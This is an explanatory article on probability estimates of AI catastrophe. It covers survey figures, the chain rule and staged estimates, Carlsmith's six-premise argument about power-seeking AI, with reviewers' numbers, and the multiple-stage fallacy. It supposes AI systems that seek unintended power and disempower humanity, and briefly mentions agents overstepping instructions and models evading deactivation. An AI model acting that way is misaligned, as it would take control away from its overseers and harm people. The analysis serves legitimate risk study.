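# Numerical probability estimates for AI risk: what they are for, how staged estimates go wrong, and how forecasts are checked

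## What it means to put a number on an AI outcome

A numerical probability estimate for AI risk is the probability, in percentages or odds, that a person or group assigns to advanced artificial intelligence causing a specified harm, most often one on the scale of human extinction. AI researchers, company executives, forecasters and survey respondents have given such estimates. They range from below 0.01%, which Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave in April 2024, to above 95%, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave.

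People who disagree this much about the danger also disagree about the value of estimating it numerically. Some value the numbers because stating one exposes the reasoning behind a belief. Others argue that a common way of producing them, multiplying the probabilities of many steps, biases the answer. Still others think the numbers are too unreliable to guide policy, however they are produced.

### Belief, frequency and odds

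Most everyday probabilities come from counting. When a car insurer gives a driver a 5% chance of making a claim this year, it has records on thousands of similar drivers, about 5 in 100 of whom claimed. But human extinction can happen at most once, and we have no comparable planets on which to count how often AI caused it. A 5% chance of AI catastrophe instead expresses a *credence*, a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest large survey of AI researchers, cautions that the survey's percentages are expert judgments about an unprecedented risk, not calculations from observed frequencies.

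One way to define a credence precisely is to compare it with a lottery. A questioner asks someone which they find more likely, drawing a red ball at random from an urn of 100 balls, five of them red, or an AI-caused extinction by 2100. If they cannot choose, their credence in extinction is 5%. If they find extinction more likely, their credence is higher, and the questioner can increase the share of red balls until they cannot choose. Textbooks often use bets for this purpose, but a bet on extinction doesn't work because no one would survive to collect the winnings.

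A person's credences must also be consistent with each other. Someone who gives 5% to extinction by 2100 must give 95% to no extinction by 2100, and cannot give 7% to extinction by 2050, because an extinction by 2050 is also an extinction by 2100. Even so, one person can report two numbers for the same risk. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to found modern AI, said in June 2024 that his own impression put the risk above 50%. His all-things-considered estimate, which takes other people's views into account, was 10–20%.

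*Odds* express the same information as the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p/(1 − p). A credence of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, and a credence of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. Odds are useful near the ends of the scale, where large differences can look small in percentages. For example, the step from 1% to 10% is smaller in percentage points than the step from 10% to 25%, but it raises the odds elevenfold (from 1:99 to 1:9), while the second step raises them only threefold (from 1:9 to 1:3). The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports these three percentages as the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the answers that AI researchers gave in December 2024 when asked about extinction or extreme disempowerment.

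A single outcome rarely shows whether a credence was wrong. Someone who gives an event a 5% chance expects it not to happen, but if it does, they weren't necessarily wrong, because one-in-twenty events sometimes happen. Critics can check a forecaster's *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies over many forecasts. Of all the events to which a forecaster gave 70%, for example, about 70% should happen. This test needs many forecasts whose outcomes are known, and if humans went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

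### Conditions and chains

Many AI estimates carry an "if". A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event on the supposition that another has happened. The notation is P(B|A), for the probability of B given A, and the definition is

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

for any A with a probability above zero. Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A), and adding a further event gives the *chain rule*:

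P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

Suppose a commuter has to take a bus, then a train, then walk to a meeting. The bus is on time on 80% of days. On 90% of those days the train is on time too, and when both are on time, she reaches the meeting on time in 95% of cases. The chance that all three happen is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684, or about 68%.

Mistakes usually happen in the middle factor. The chain rule requires the train's record on days when the bus was on time. Over all days, the train might be on time only 78% of the time, because snow that delays the bus tends to delay the train too. Using 0.78 in the product would give about 59%, nine points too low, even though 78% is a correct statistic about the train. The 68% also covers only this one sequence. On some mornings the bus fails and she gets there on time by taxi, so her overall chance of being punctual is higher.

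To make a *staged estimate*, the estimator splits an AI outcome into steps and multiplies the conditional probability of each, using the chain rule. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for example, built one from six premises. A *direct estimate* is a single probability for the whole outcome. Critics of staged estimates allege a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which the estimator makes an outcome look improbable by listing many steps and giving each too low a conditional probability.

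It can be hard to tell whether an estimate is staged or direct. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and another of the field's founding figures, said in July 2023 that he arrived at a probability of around 20% for a catastrophic outcome. His inputs included a 50% probability that AI would reach human-level ability within a decade and a better-than-even chance that AI, or people using it, would act against humanity at scale. If these are stages in a chain, their product is more than 25%, so another input or rounding must have lowered the total.

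The chain rule also helps with reading published figures. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly polls a standing panel of AI experts, asked them about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave this a 62% probability before the end of 2050. On the supposition that such an event occurs, the experts gave 50% to its coming by 2035. Anyone who quotes that 50% alone has dropped the condition. If the supposition means "occurs by 2050", the probability of an event by 2035 is about 0.62 × 0.5 = 0.31. (The 31% is rough, since the product of two medians need not equal the median of the respondents' own products.)

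### How p(doom) became a public number

*P(doom)* is the informal name for the probability a person assigns to an AI-caused *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. The term seems to go back to May 2009, when the programmer Tim Tyler used it in a comment on LessWrong, a forum of the "rationalist" community, whose members habitually state their beliefs as probabilities. It remained jargon among forum members and AI researchers until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton and Bengio began to warn the public about AI. By that summer, news outlets were explaining p(doom) to general readers.

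The term p(doom) doesn't specify an event or a date. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, take it to typically mean the probability of human extinction within the 21st century. They write p(doom|TAI) for the probability of extinction following the arrival of transformative AI, which they define as AI that allows unaided machines to do every economically valuable task better than humans. Someone who gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving this century, and extinction this century a 20% chance if it does, can truthfully report a p(doom) of either 20% or about 10%.

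Other estimates cover much more than extinction. Paul Christiano, who later led research at the US AI Safety Institute, wrote in April 2023 that he saw about a 50% chance of humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about a 20% chance of an AI takeover. A headline reported the 50% figure as the chance that AI "ends in 'doom'".

Reports of an estimate can just as easily change or omit its deadline. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this accurately in the body of the article, but the summary at the top gives the period as "this decade", which ends about six years earlier, and the headline gives only "10%", with no date.

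An estimate's conditions matter as much as its dates. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) reports two higher personal estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% and named no time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Williams may be the more pessimistic of the two, but these figures don't establish that. His overall estimate could be much lower than 70% if he thinks governments or companies will probably act, and Irving's 50% could be spread over centuries.

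### Current figures side by side

Surveys and panels at least have written questions. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has polled researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It collected the answers for its latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, and that 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it drew its list from.

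The Forecasting Research Institute's figures come from Wave 9 of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The last row of the table comes from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and covers only the arrival of the technology, not any harm from it.

| Respondents | Event | Deadline and condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel, May–June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe in which over a tenth of the world's population dies within five years | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100, if AI progress is slow | Median 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
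| Same panel | Same event | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100, if AI progress by 2030 is rapid | Median 1% / 5% / 10% |
| Same panel | Deaths on the same scale from any cause | By 2100, if AI progress by 2030 is rapid | Median 15% |
| Same panel | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By the end of 2050, no condition | Median 62% |
| AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey, December 2024, as reported by Portfolio | Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No deadline, no condition | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
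| Metaculus forecasters, April 2026, as cited by Growiec and Prettner | Arrival of transformative AI | No condition stated | Median 2032 |

The expert panel (by 2100, with rapid progress) and the AI Impacts researchers both gave a median of 10%, but they answered questions about different events, so the matching figures don't show that the two groups agree. Neither event includes the other. An AI-assisted pandemic that kills a billion people, after which humanity recovers, counts only for the panel's question, while a future in which everyone survives but people permanently lose all say over their affairs counts only for the researchers' question.

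The panel's 10% also depends on a strong assumption, the rapid scenario, in which AI by 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. In the slow scenario, AI by then is only a capable assistant to human workers. To get an overall figure, a reader must supply a probability for each scenario. Someone who accepts the panel's two medians for 2100, gives rapid progress 30% and treats everything else as slow gets 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%. With 80% on rapid progress, the total is 8.4%. Two people can therefore quote different risks while disagreeing only about how fast AI will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the rapid scenario as raising the risk roughly fivefold, which fits the medians for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the risk rises from 0.08% to 1%, more than twelvefold.

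The size of the harm matters even more. For 2050, the same panel gave 62% to an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and between 1% and 5%, depending on the scenario, to one that kills a tenth of humanity. Sources use the word "catastrophe" for harms of very different sizes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Its 272 participants judged that, with business as usual, 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% probability of "catastrophic outcomes" between 2025 and 2030. These probabilities are much higher than the panel's 1% by 2030, but they cover much smaller harms. The study's examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss, which need not involve any deaths, whereas the panel's 1% was for the death of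 a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people.

A figure for AI risk is also easy to confuse with a figure for risk from all causes. In the rapid-progress scenario, the panel's median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is 10% from AI and 15% from any cause. The institute also calculated the ratio of AI risk to total risk for each expert. The median ratio was about two-thirds in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one.

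A survey's summary figure also depends on whether it is a mean or a median. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the mean is nearly twice the median because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. 26% gave at least a 25% chance to the worst outcomes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the same question in the 2023 survey. The apparent trend therefore depends on the choice of average too, since the median doubled between the two surveys while the mean rose by about an eighth.

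The 2023 survey also included a version of the question limited to the next 100 years, which drew the same 5% median and a somewhat lower mean, 14.4%. The deadline made strikingly little difference, though a consistent respondent would give the 100-year version a probability no higher than the version without a deadline, since the latter also covers any catastrophe within the century. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which describes the survey, reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

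Who answers can matter more than any of this. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard University asked their audience an adapted version of the AI Impacts question beforehand and got a mean of 50.5%, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. People who choose to attend such an event are not a random sample. But the organisers also added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" development, offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in, and asked more than two years later, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the audience itself.

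Estimates of the form "if advanced AI arrives" have a further difficulty, because the arrival date is itself uncertain and depends on how the question is asked. The median date in the Metaculus row means that forecasters give a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the 50% date is 2042 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for machines that can take over every occupation. These milestones sound almost the same, and AI Impacts does not know why the dates are 56 years apart. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues gave some respondents a probability and asked for the year, and gave others a year and asked for the probability. For the every-task milestone, the first method produced a 50% date 17 years away, and the second produced one 34 years away.

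## The case for stating numbers: they show the model behind a belief

These figures shift a lot with the wording of a question, and most of the people who defend stating them agree that they are rough. They still want the numbers because a number gives other people something definite to disagree with, and a separate number for each step of an argument shows which step the disagreement is about.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) put the chance of a particular kind of AI catastrophe by 2070 at about 5% and asked readers to hold the number "very lightly". He gave a number because he thought a phrase such as "significant risk" would convey his views less clearly and make productive disagreement harder. He also pointed out that people who decline to forecast the future still act, often in ways that amount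 to bets about it.

### Why not just say "unlikely"?

The blogger Scott Alexander argues for this at more length in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Suppose a team of experts studies whether people can land on Mars by 2050 and concludes that it is "very unlikely". Reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then is also very unlikely, though only Andromeda would require overturning known physics. Percentages let the team distinguish these cases without inventing a graded list of phrases and teaching everyone what each one means. A space agency might plan differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance, but "unlikely" covers both.

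Alexander doesn't think that a number implies much knowledge. Someone should give heads a 50% chance if they know a coin is fair, and also if they suspect it is biased but have no idea which way. The 50% describes how likely each outcome is, and a listener can ask separately how much evidence supports it. He gives a similar answer to people who complain that probabilities have become a substitute for reasoning. Bengio's 20%, like the statement that climatologists believe in global warming, tells a listener what well-informed people concluded. Neither is an argument, and anyone who wants to know the reasons has to read those people's work.

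AI is a harder case than coins or rockets, and Alexander grants that people should hold their probabilities about it more lightly. He also claims that someone with no knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. The podcast episode *contra scott alexander on probability* disputes all five of his arguments, including what he says about 50%. A familiar problem with starting at 50% is that the number depends on how a person divides up the possibilities. "Destroyed" gets one-half if the only alternative is "not destroyed", but one-third if the alternatives are "damaged" and "unharmed". This doesn't undermine Alexander's main point, because he thinks nobody is that ignorant. People know that most technologies haven't destroyed the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a minor invention such as a new nutcracker.

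Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, focuses on how numbers help public debate. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he observes that people at congressional hearings and policy workshops on AI assume the risks are big enough to matter, but hardly any of them state the belief they start from. Once the estimates of experts and accurate forecasters are on record, a newcomer can say that they are much less worried than both groups and explain what those groups missed. The estimates are useful for this even if both groups are wrong. Karger compares this to inflation forecasting, where the Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected regular predictions since the 1960s, so researchers can see how expectations change.

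He is less confident that officials will use such forecasts, because a policymaker can't easily rely on a "black box number" from strangers recruited online. Analysts who can explain the mechanisms behind a decision are easier to rely on, which is a reason to publish the steps along with the total.

### What rounding costs

A vague phrase can mislead the person relying on it. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the Bay of Pigs invasion had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro, but in their report to President Kennedy they wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author meant "not too good", while Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) begins with this episode and then measures how much information such phrases lose.

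Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015, in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. One of the 380 questions was whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Then they replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the range that a verbal expression covers, and scored it again.

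Analysts who write only "we judge that" something will happen are in effect using two ranges, above and below 50%. Rounding forecasts to the midpoint of their range turns both 5% and 40% into 25%. Low, medium and high confidence make three ranges, and US intelligence guidelines list phrases for seven. The table shows how much rounding increases the Brier score on average.

| Forecasters | Two ranges | Three ranges | Seven equal ranges | Seven ranges in the 2015 US guidelines |
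|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 31.4% | 11.8% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Untrained, working alone | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Trained, working in teams | 48.6% | 17.8% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Superforecasters | 562.0% | 236.1% | 40.4% | 6.1% |

Superforecasters, here the top 2% of each year's participants, lost by far the most. Their percentages look so extreme partly because their errors were very small to begin with and a few questions pull up the average. Their median loss with two ranges was 142%. Education and numeracy barely predicted who benefited from precision, but an hour of training in probability helped.

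The study is strong evidence against using only "likely" and "unlikely". It is much weaker evidence that most people need percentages, since limiting them to seven well-defined phrases made their forecasts only slightly less accurate. On a deliberately conservative test, even the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish only about 11 levels of probability, compared with the hundred that Alexander recommends.

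The data also apply less well to AI risk than to North Korea. On average, people made these forecasts 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues warn that the data don't apply to forecasts several years ahead. Many estimates of AI catastrophe are also near the bottom of the probability scale. Friedman told the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision helped especially with very rare events, but the published results show this clearly only for superforecasters. For events they gave less than about a 14% chance, rounding their estimates to seven equal ranges raised their median error by 32%. For participants as a whole, it lowered the median error by 0.5%. This rounding turns both 5% and 10% into 7%, so the difference between those two estimates may be meaningful from a superforecaster but mean very little from most other people.

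Better accuracy might not lead to better decisions either. *The Probability Conflation* (2023), a sceptical reply to Philip Tetlock and other forecasting researchers, challenges them to prove that refining a military estimate from 15% to 17% makes a practical difference. But some governments evidently expect forecasts to be useful. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) lists a continuing British programme, Cosmic Bazaar, and a RAND initiative that advises the US government.

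### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, meaning AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they model the world well enough to represent what they would gain from having power over people. He worries that their objectives will be faulty in ways that lead them to seek power their designers never meant them to have.

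| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
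| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The last figure is the product of all six:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Every value after the first is conditional on the earlier premises, so the 65% beside premise 4 isn't Carlsmith's overall probability that runaway AI will do a trillion dollars of damage.

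He based the 65% for the first premise on his own forecast of AI progress and invited readers to substitute theirs. He gave the second premise 80% because planning and strategic awareness seemed useful for so many tasks, though he allowed that companies might manage with collections of specialised systems. He found the third premise harder to judge. He expected a fully aligned system to be very difficult to build, but thought developers might only have to remove the power-seeking that would appear in situations the system actually encounters, and that testing would reveal many problems before deployment.

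If premise 3 is true, though, developers will have dangerous systems that are tempting to use, and Carlsmith expected the less responsible developers to use them. His main reason for doubting premise 4 was that smaller accidents would probably come first and give people a chance to respond. On premise 5, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of disempowering everyone. But a world that had already let AI do that much damage would be in serious trouble. He admitted that he hadn't thought much about premise 6.

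Carlsmith acknowledged that his total was uncertain. When he entered low-end and high-end values for the premises, the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also regarded the product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

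In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The original estimate was useful because it gave a value for each of the six premises, but the note doesn't update those values, so readers can't tell which premises he changed his mind about. *AI Probability Trees*, another writer's summary of the argument, warns that he no longer fully endorses the original values. The revised figure is now old too, since he gave it six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic.

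In a May 2023 essay, Carlsmith set out a general limit on such revisions. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence in something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. This is because a person's credence today should equal the average of the credences they expect to have later. If he had thought in 2021 that he would probably reach 10%, that average would already have been above 5%, and he should have stated a higher number at once. By the same rule, someone who dismisses the risk of AI catastrophe as only 1% should be at least 90% sure that they will never get to 10%.

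### Changing one premise

Since each premise has its own number, a reader can suppose that one of them is true and work out what follows. To conditionalise on premise 1, divide the product by that premise's probability:

0.051 / 0.65 ≈ 0.079

On Carlsmith's values, the risk is about 7.9% if APS systems become feasible by 2070. Someone who gives premise 1 a 90% probability and accepts the rest gets 0.90 × 0.079, or about 7.1%. Even certainty about premise 1 would only bring the total to 7.9%, so Carlsmith can't have got past 10% just by becoming surer that advanced AI is coming. He must have raised his probability for at least one later premise, or put more weight on catastrophes that don't fit all six premises.

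It is doubtful, however, that the rest would stay fixed. Premise 1 covers any date up to 2070, and evidence that makes arrival by then almost certain usually makes an early arrival more likely as well. Part of Carlsmith's hope on premise 3 was that "50 years is a long time to make progress" on controlling what AI systems aim for. If APS systems arrive in the early 2030s, safety researchers lose most of that time, and governments have less time to prepare for accidents. Suppose that this raises premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 50% each. With premise 1 at 90%, the total becomes

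0.90 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.65 × 0.50 × 0.95 ≈ 0.11

which is more than double the original figure. An early arrival could also help in one way, since the dangerous systems would resemble today's more closely and researchers could learn more about them in advance.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears most directly on premise 1. The Metaculus forecasters' median date for transformative AI is 2032, and researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Both milestones are more demanding than Carlsmith's, which requires superiority only at some powerful tasks, so both forecasts suggest a probability well above 65% for premise 1. AI companies also now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks. This counts against Carlsmith's reason for doubting premise 2, which was that industry might manage without such systems.

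The later premises are harder to update. When an agent oversteps its instructions, the incident supports premises 3 and 4, because it shows that developers don't fully control what they deploy. But it is also the kind of early warning that Carlsmith hoped would lead people to fix the problem. No AI accident has caused anywhere near a trillion dollars in damage, so there is no record of how governments would respond to one, which we would need to update premise 5. Premise 6 is mostly a judgment about what would make the future valuable, and news about AI hardly affects it.

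### Where the reviewers disagree

Twelve people who reviewed the report gave their own numbers. The table shows the ten who answered in Carlsmith's format with few or no gaps, ordered by their overall estimates. The last column shows each person's estimate assuming premise 1 is true, calculated by multiplying their values for the remaining premises.

| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall, by 2070 | If premise 1 is true |
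|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% | 17% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 6.4% |
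| **Carlsmith** | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 7.9% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 14% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% | 15% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 46% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% | 57% |

The philosopher David Wallace and the anonymous reviewer both arrived at 2%, but for different reasons that their totals alone don't show. Wallace gave APS systems a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070. If he became convinced that they were about to arrive, his estimate would rise to about 17%, twice Carlsmith's figure under the same assumption. The anonymous reviewer already thought it 90% likely that they would be feasible, but expected early accidents and feedback to prevent a trillion-dollar failure. If the reviewer became convinced that the systems were about to arrive, the reviewer's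 estimate would rise only from about 2% to 2.5%.

The table also shows how modest differences can add up to a large gap. Leopold Aschenbrenner's total is about a tenth of Carlsmith's, yet they gave identical answers on incentives, alignment and trillion-dollar damage. Carlsmith's estimates are 2.6 times as high for feasibility, 2 times as high for disempowerment and 1.9 times as high for whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe, which multiply to about 9.9. On the last point, Aschenbrenner thought that the AI systems in control might have values only slightly different from ours, or even better ones. That disagreement is as much about ethics as technology, and more evidence on AI progress wouldn't settle it.

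Nearly all of the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and the philosopher David Thorstad's comes from two premises. Thorstad gave 0.1% to alignment being much harder and 0.5% to disempowerment. Arguing about how soon APS systems will arrive would be a waste of time, since Thorstad gave premise 1 a higher probability than Carlsmith did.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered a three-premise version that Carlsmith had put in an appendix. It asks whether APS systems will be feasible, whether aligned ones will be much harder to build, and whether misaligned ones will disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale. Carlsmith's values were 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to just under 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave

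0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

Timing explains little of this difference. Soares's first value, the one for timing, is only 1.3 times Carlsmith's, while his second is 2.7 times as high and his third nearly 5 times. However, most of the chance he gave to survival came from cases where humanity has more time than he expected. He would also give humanity much better odds if human-level AI came after 2070, which is another reason to doubt that the probabilities of the later premises stay the same when the arrival date changes.

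Soares thought even 77% was too low, partly because he distrusts multiplying stages at all. Kokotajlo shared that worry. The six values in his row multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, so the template leaves out a large part of what he believes.

People can also attach different meanings to the same premise. Soares wrote that he was using his own, broader concept of a dangerous AI system instead of Carlsmith's definition, so some of the gap between 85% and 65% may come from the different definitions. Carlsmith had acknowledged that his premises were too imprecise for a prediction market, and that people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently. Superforecasters were still able to answer questions on the same premises later, which they could hardly have done with a phrase like "significant risk".

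### A condition is different from an intervention

Conditional numbers can badly mislead anyone who chooses a policy by finding the condition under which the risk is lowest and trying to bring it about. P(catastrophe | a pause happens) is the risk in worlds where AI developers pause, and those worlds differ from the others in more than the pause. For example, governments may be much more likely to impose a pause after a frightening accident, when the danger is already high.

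Suppose AI turns out to be alarming in 50 of 100 equally likely possible worlds and calm in the other 50. A pause halves the risk of catastrophe in both kinds of world, but pauses mostly happen in the alarming ones.

| | Pause | No pause |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 40 worlds, 20% risk | 10 worlds, 40% risk |
| Calm | 10 worlds, 2% risk | 40 worlds, 4% risk |
| All | 50 worlds, 16.4% risk | 50 worlds, 11.2% risk |

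The bottom row shows the conditional probabilities. The risk given a pause is (40 × 20% + 10 × 2%) / 50 = 16.4%, and the risk given no pause is (10 × 40% + 40 × 4%) / 50 = 11.2%. If every world paused, however, the risk would be (50 × 20% + 50 × 2%) / 100 = 11%, and if none did, it would be 22%. Researchers who study causation write these last two probabilities as P(catastrophe | do(pause)) and P(catastrophe | do(no pause)), where "do" means that someone imposes or prevents the pause regardless of the kind of world. Someone who read the conditional probabilities as the effects of pausing would wrongly conclude that a pause raises the risk.

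The error can also go in the opposite direction. If the societies that pause are the ones that were already careful, they will probably do more safety research as well, and the conditional figure will overstate the effect of the pause by including the effect of that research.

Karger describes a study with real examples of both kinds of link. Participants who were sceptical of AI risk put it at 0.1%, but said they would raise this to 1% if an independent body concluded that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. That finding would be evidence that the models were dangerous, but it wouldn't make them more dangerous, so banning such evaluations wouldn't reduce the risk. The more worried participants said that a war between major powers would also change their estimates dramatically. Karger suggests that they may see war as a sign of an unstable world,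 or as something that would speed up investment in AI. The conditional probability is the same either way, but preventing the war would itself reduce the risk from AI only if the second explanation is right.

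## The case against multiplying stages

Soares's distrust of multiplying stages goes back to Yudkowsky's 2016 argument against what he named the multiple-stage fallacy. Yudkowsky claimed that a long enough list of steps can make almost any outcome look improbable, even one that later happens. He said he had never used this style of reasoning and advised everyone else not to.

### Nate Silver's six stages

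His main example was a forecast by Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the news site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an online encyclopedia entry on Yudkowsky's argument, Silver named six stages that Trump had to survive: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, so the chance of surviving all six was at most

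0.5⁶ = 1/64 ≈ 1.6%

The statistician Peter Bruce describes the same calculation in Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*

Yudkowsky's argument is about the middle of the race. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages, and his chance on prediction markets was 75%, according to Arbital. Silver's values implied 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% for the two remaining stages. Trump's win doesn't by itself show that 2% was wrong, and on Arbital's account a low figure may have been reasonable in August. The likelier mistake was to think that, after passing the earlier stages, Trump would still have no better than an even chance at each remaining one.

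The 75% benchmark is rather generous. Political Wire (2016) quotes Silver's observation that Trump's chances on the betting exchange Betfair fell from about 70% in late March to 56% by 1 April. Silver also thought the bettors were inconsistent, because they gave a 63% chance to a convention with more than one ballot. That left at most a 37% chance of Trump winning on the first ballot, so at least 19 of his 56 points had to come from wins on later ballots. Still, 56% is more than double 25%. A better reason for caution is that the market price reflects only one way of passing four stages, and bettors would have given Trump a lower chance if he had barely passed them.

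Correcting the last two stages wouldn't have changed the forecast much either. With 75% for both together, the total is 0.5⁴ × 0.75, or about 4.7%. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, mentions Silver's later claim that he should have started from 10–12%. To reach that total with six equal stages, each would have to be about 69%, so the first four stages would have to rise too. It's also unclear how much the multiplication contributed to the 2%, since Morris (2016) recalls that Silver's team had compared Trump to Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, two weak past candidates.

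*A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) tests Silver's method by applying it to every candidate. There were originally 17, and each had to keep attention, withstand scrutiny, win early states and collect delegates. If the same reasoning gives each of them 2%, the total is 34%, but it should be 100% because somebody had to win. This refutes Silver only if he would have given the others equally poor odds at each stage. He could consistently have given a candidate with the party's backing 80% or 90% at several stages. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam reply that the others, if anything, had a harder task, because Trump was leading in the polls.

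### Too little conditioning

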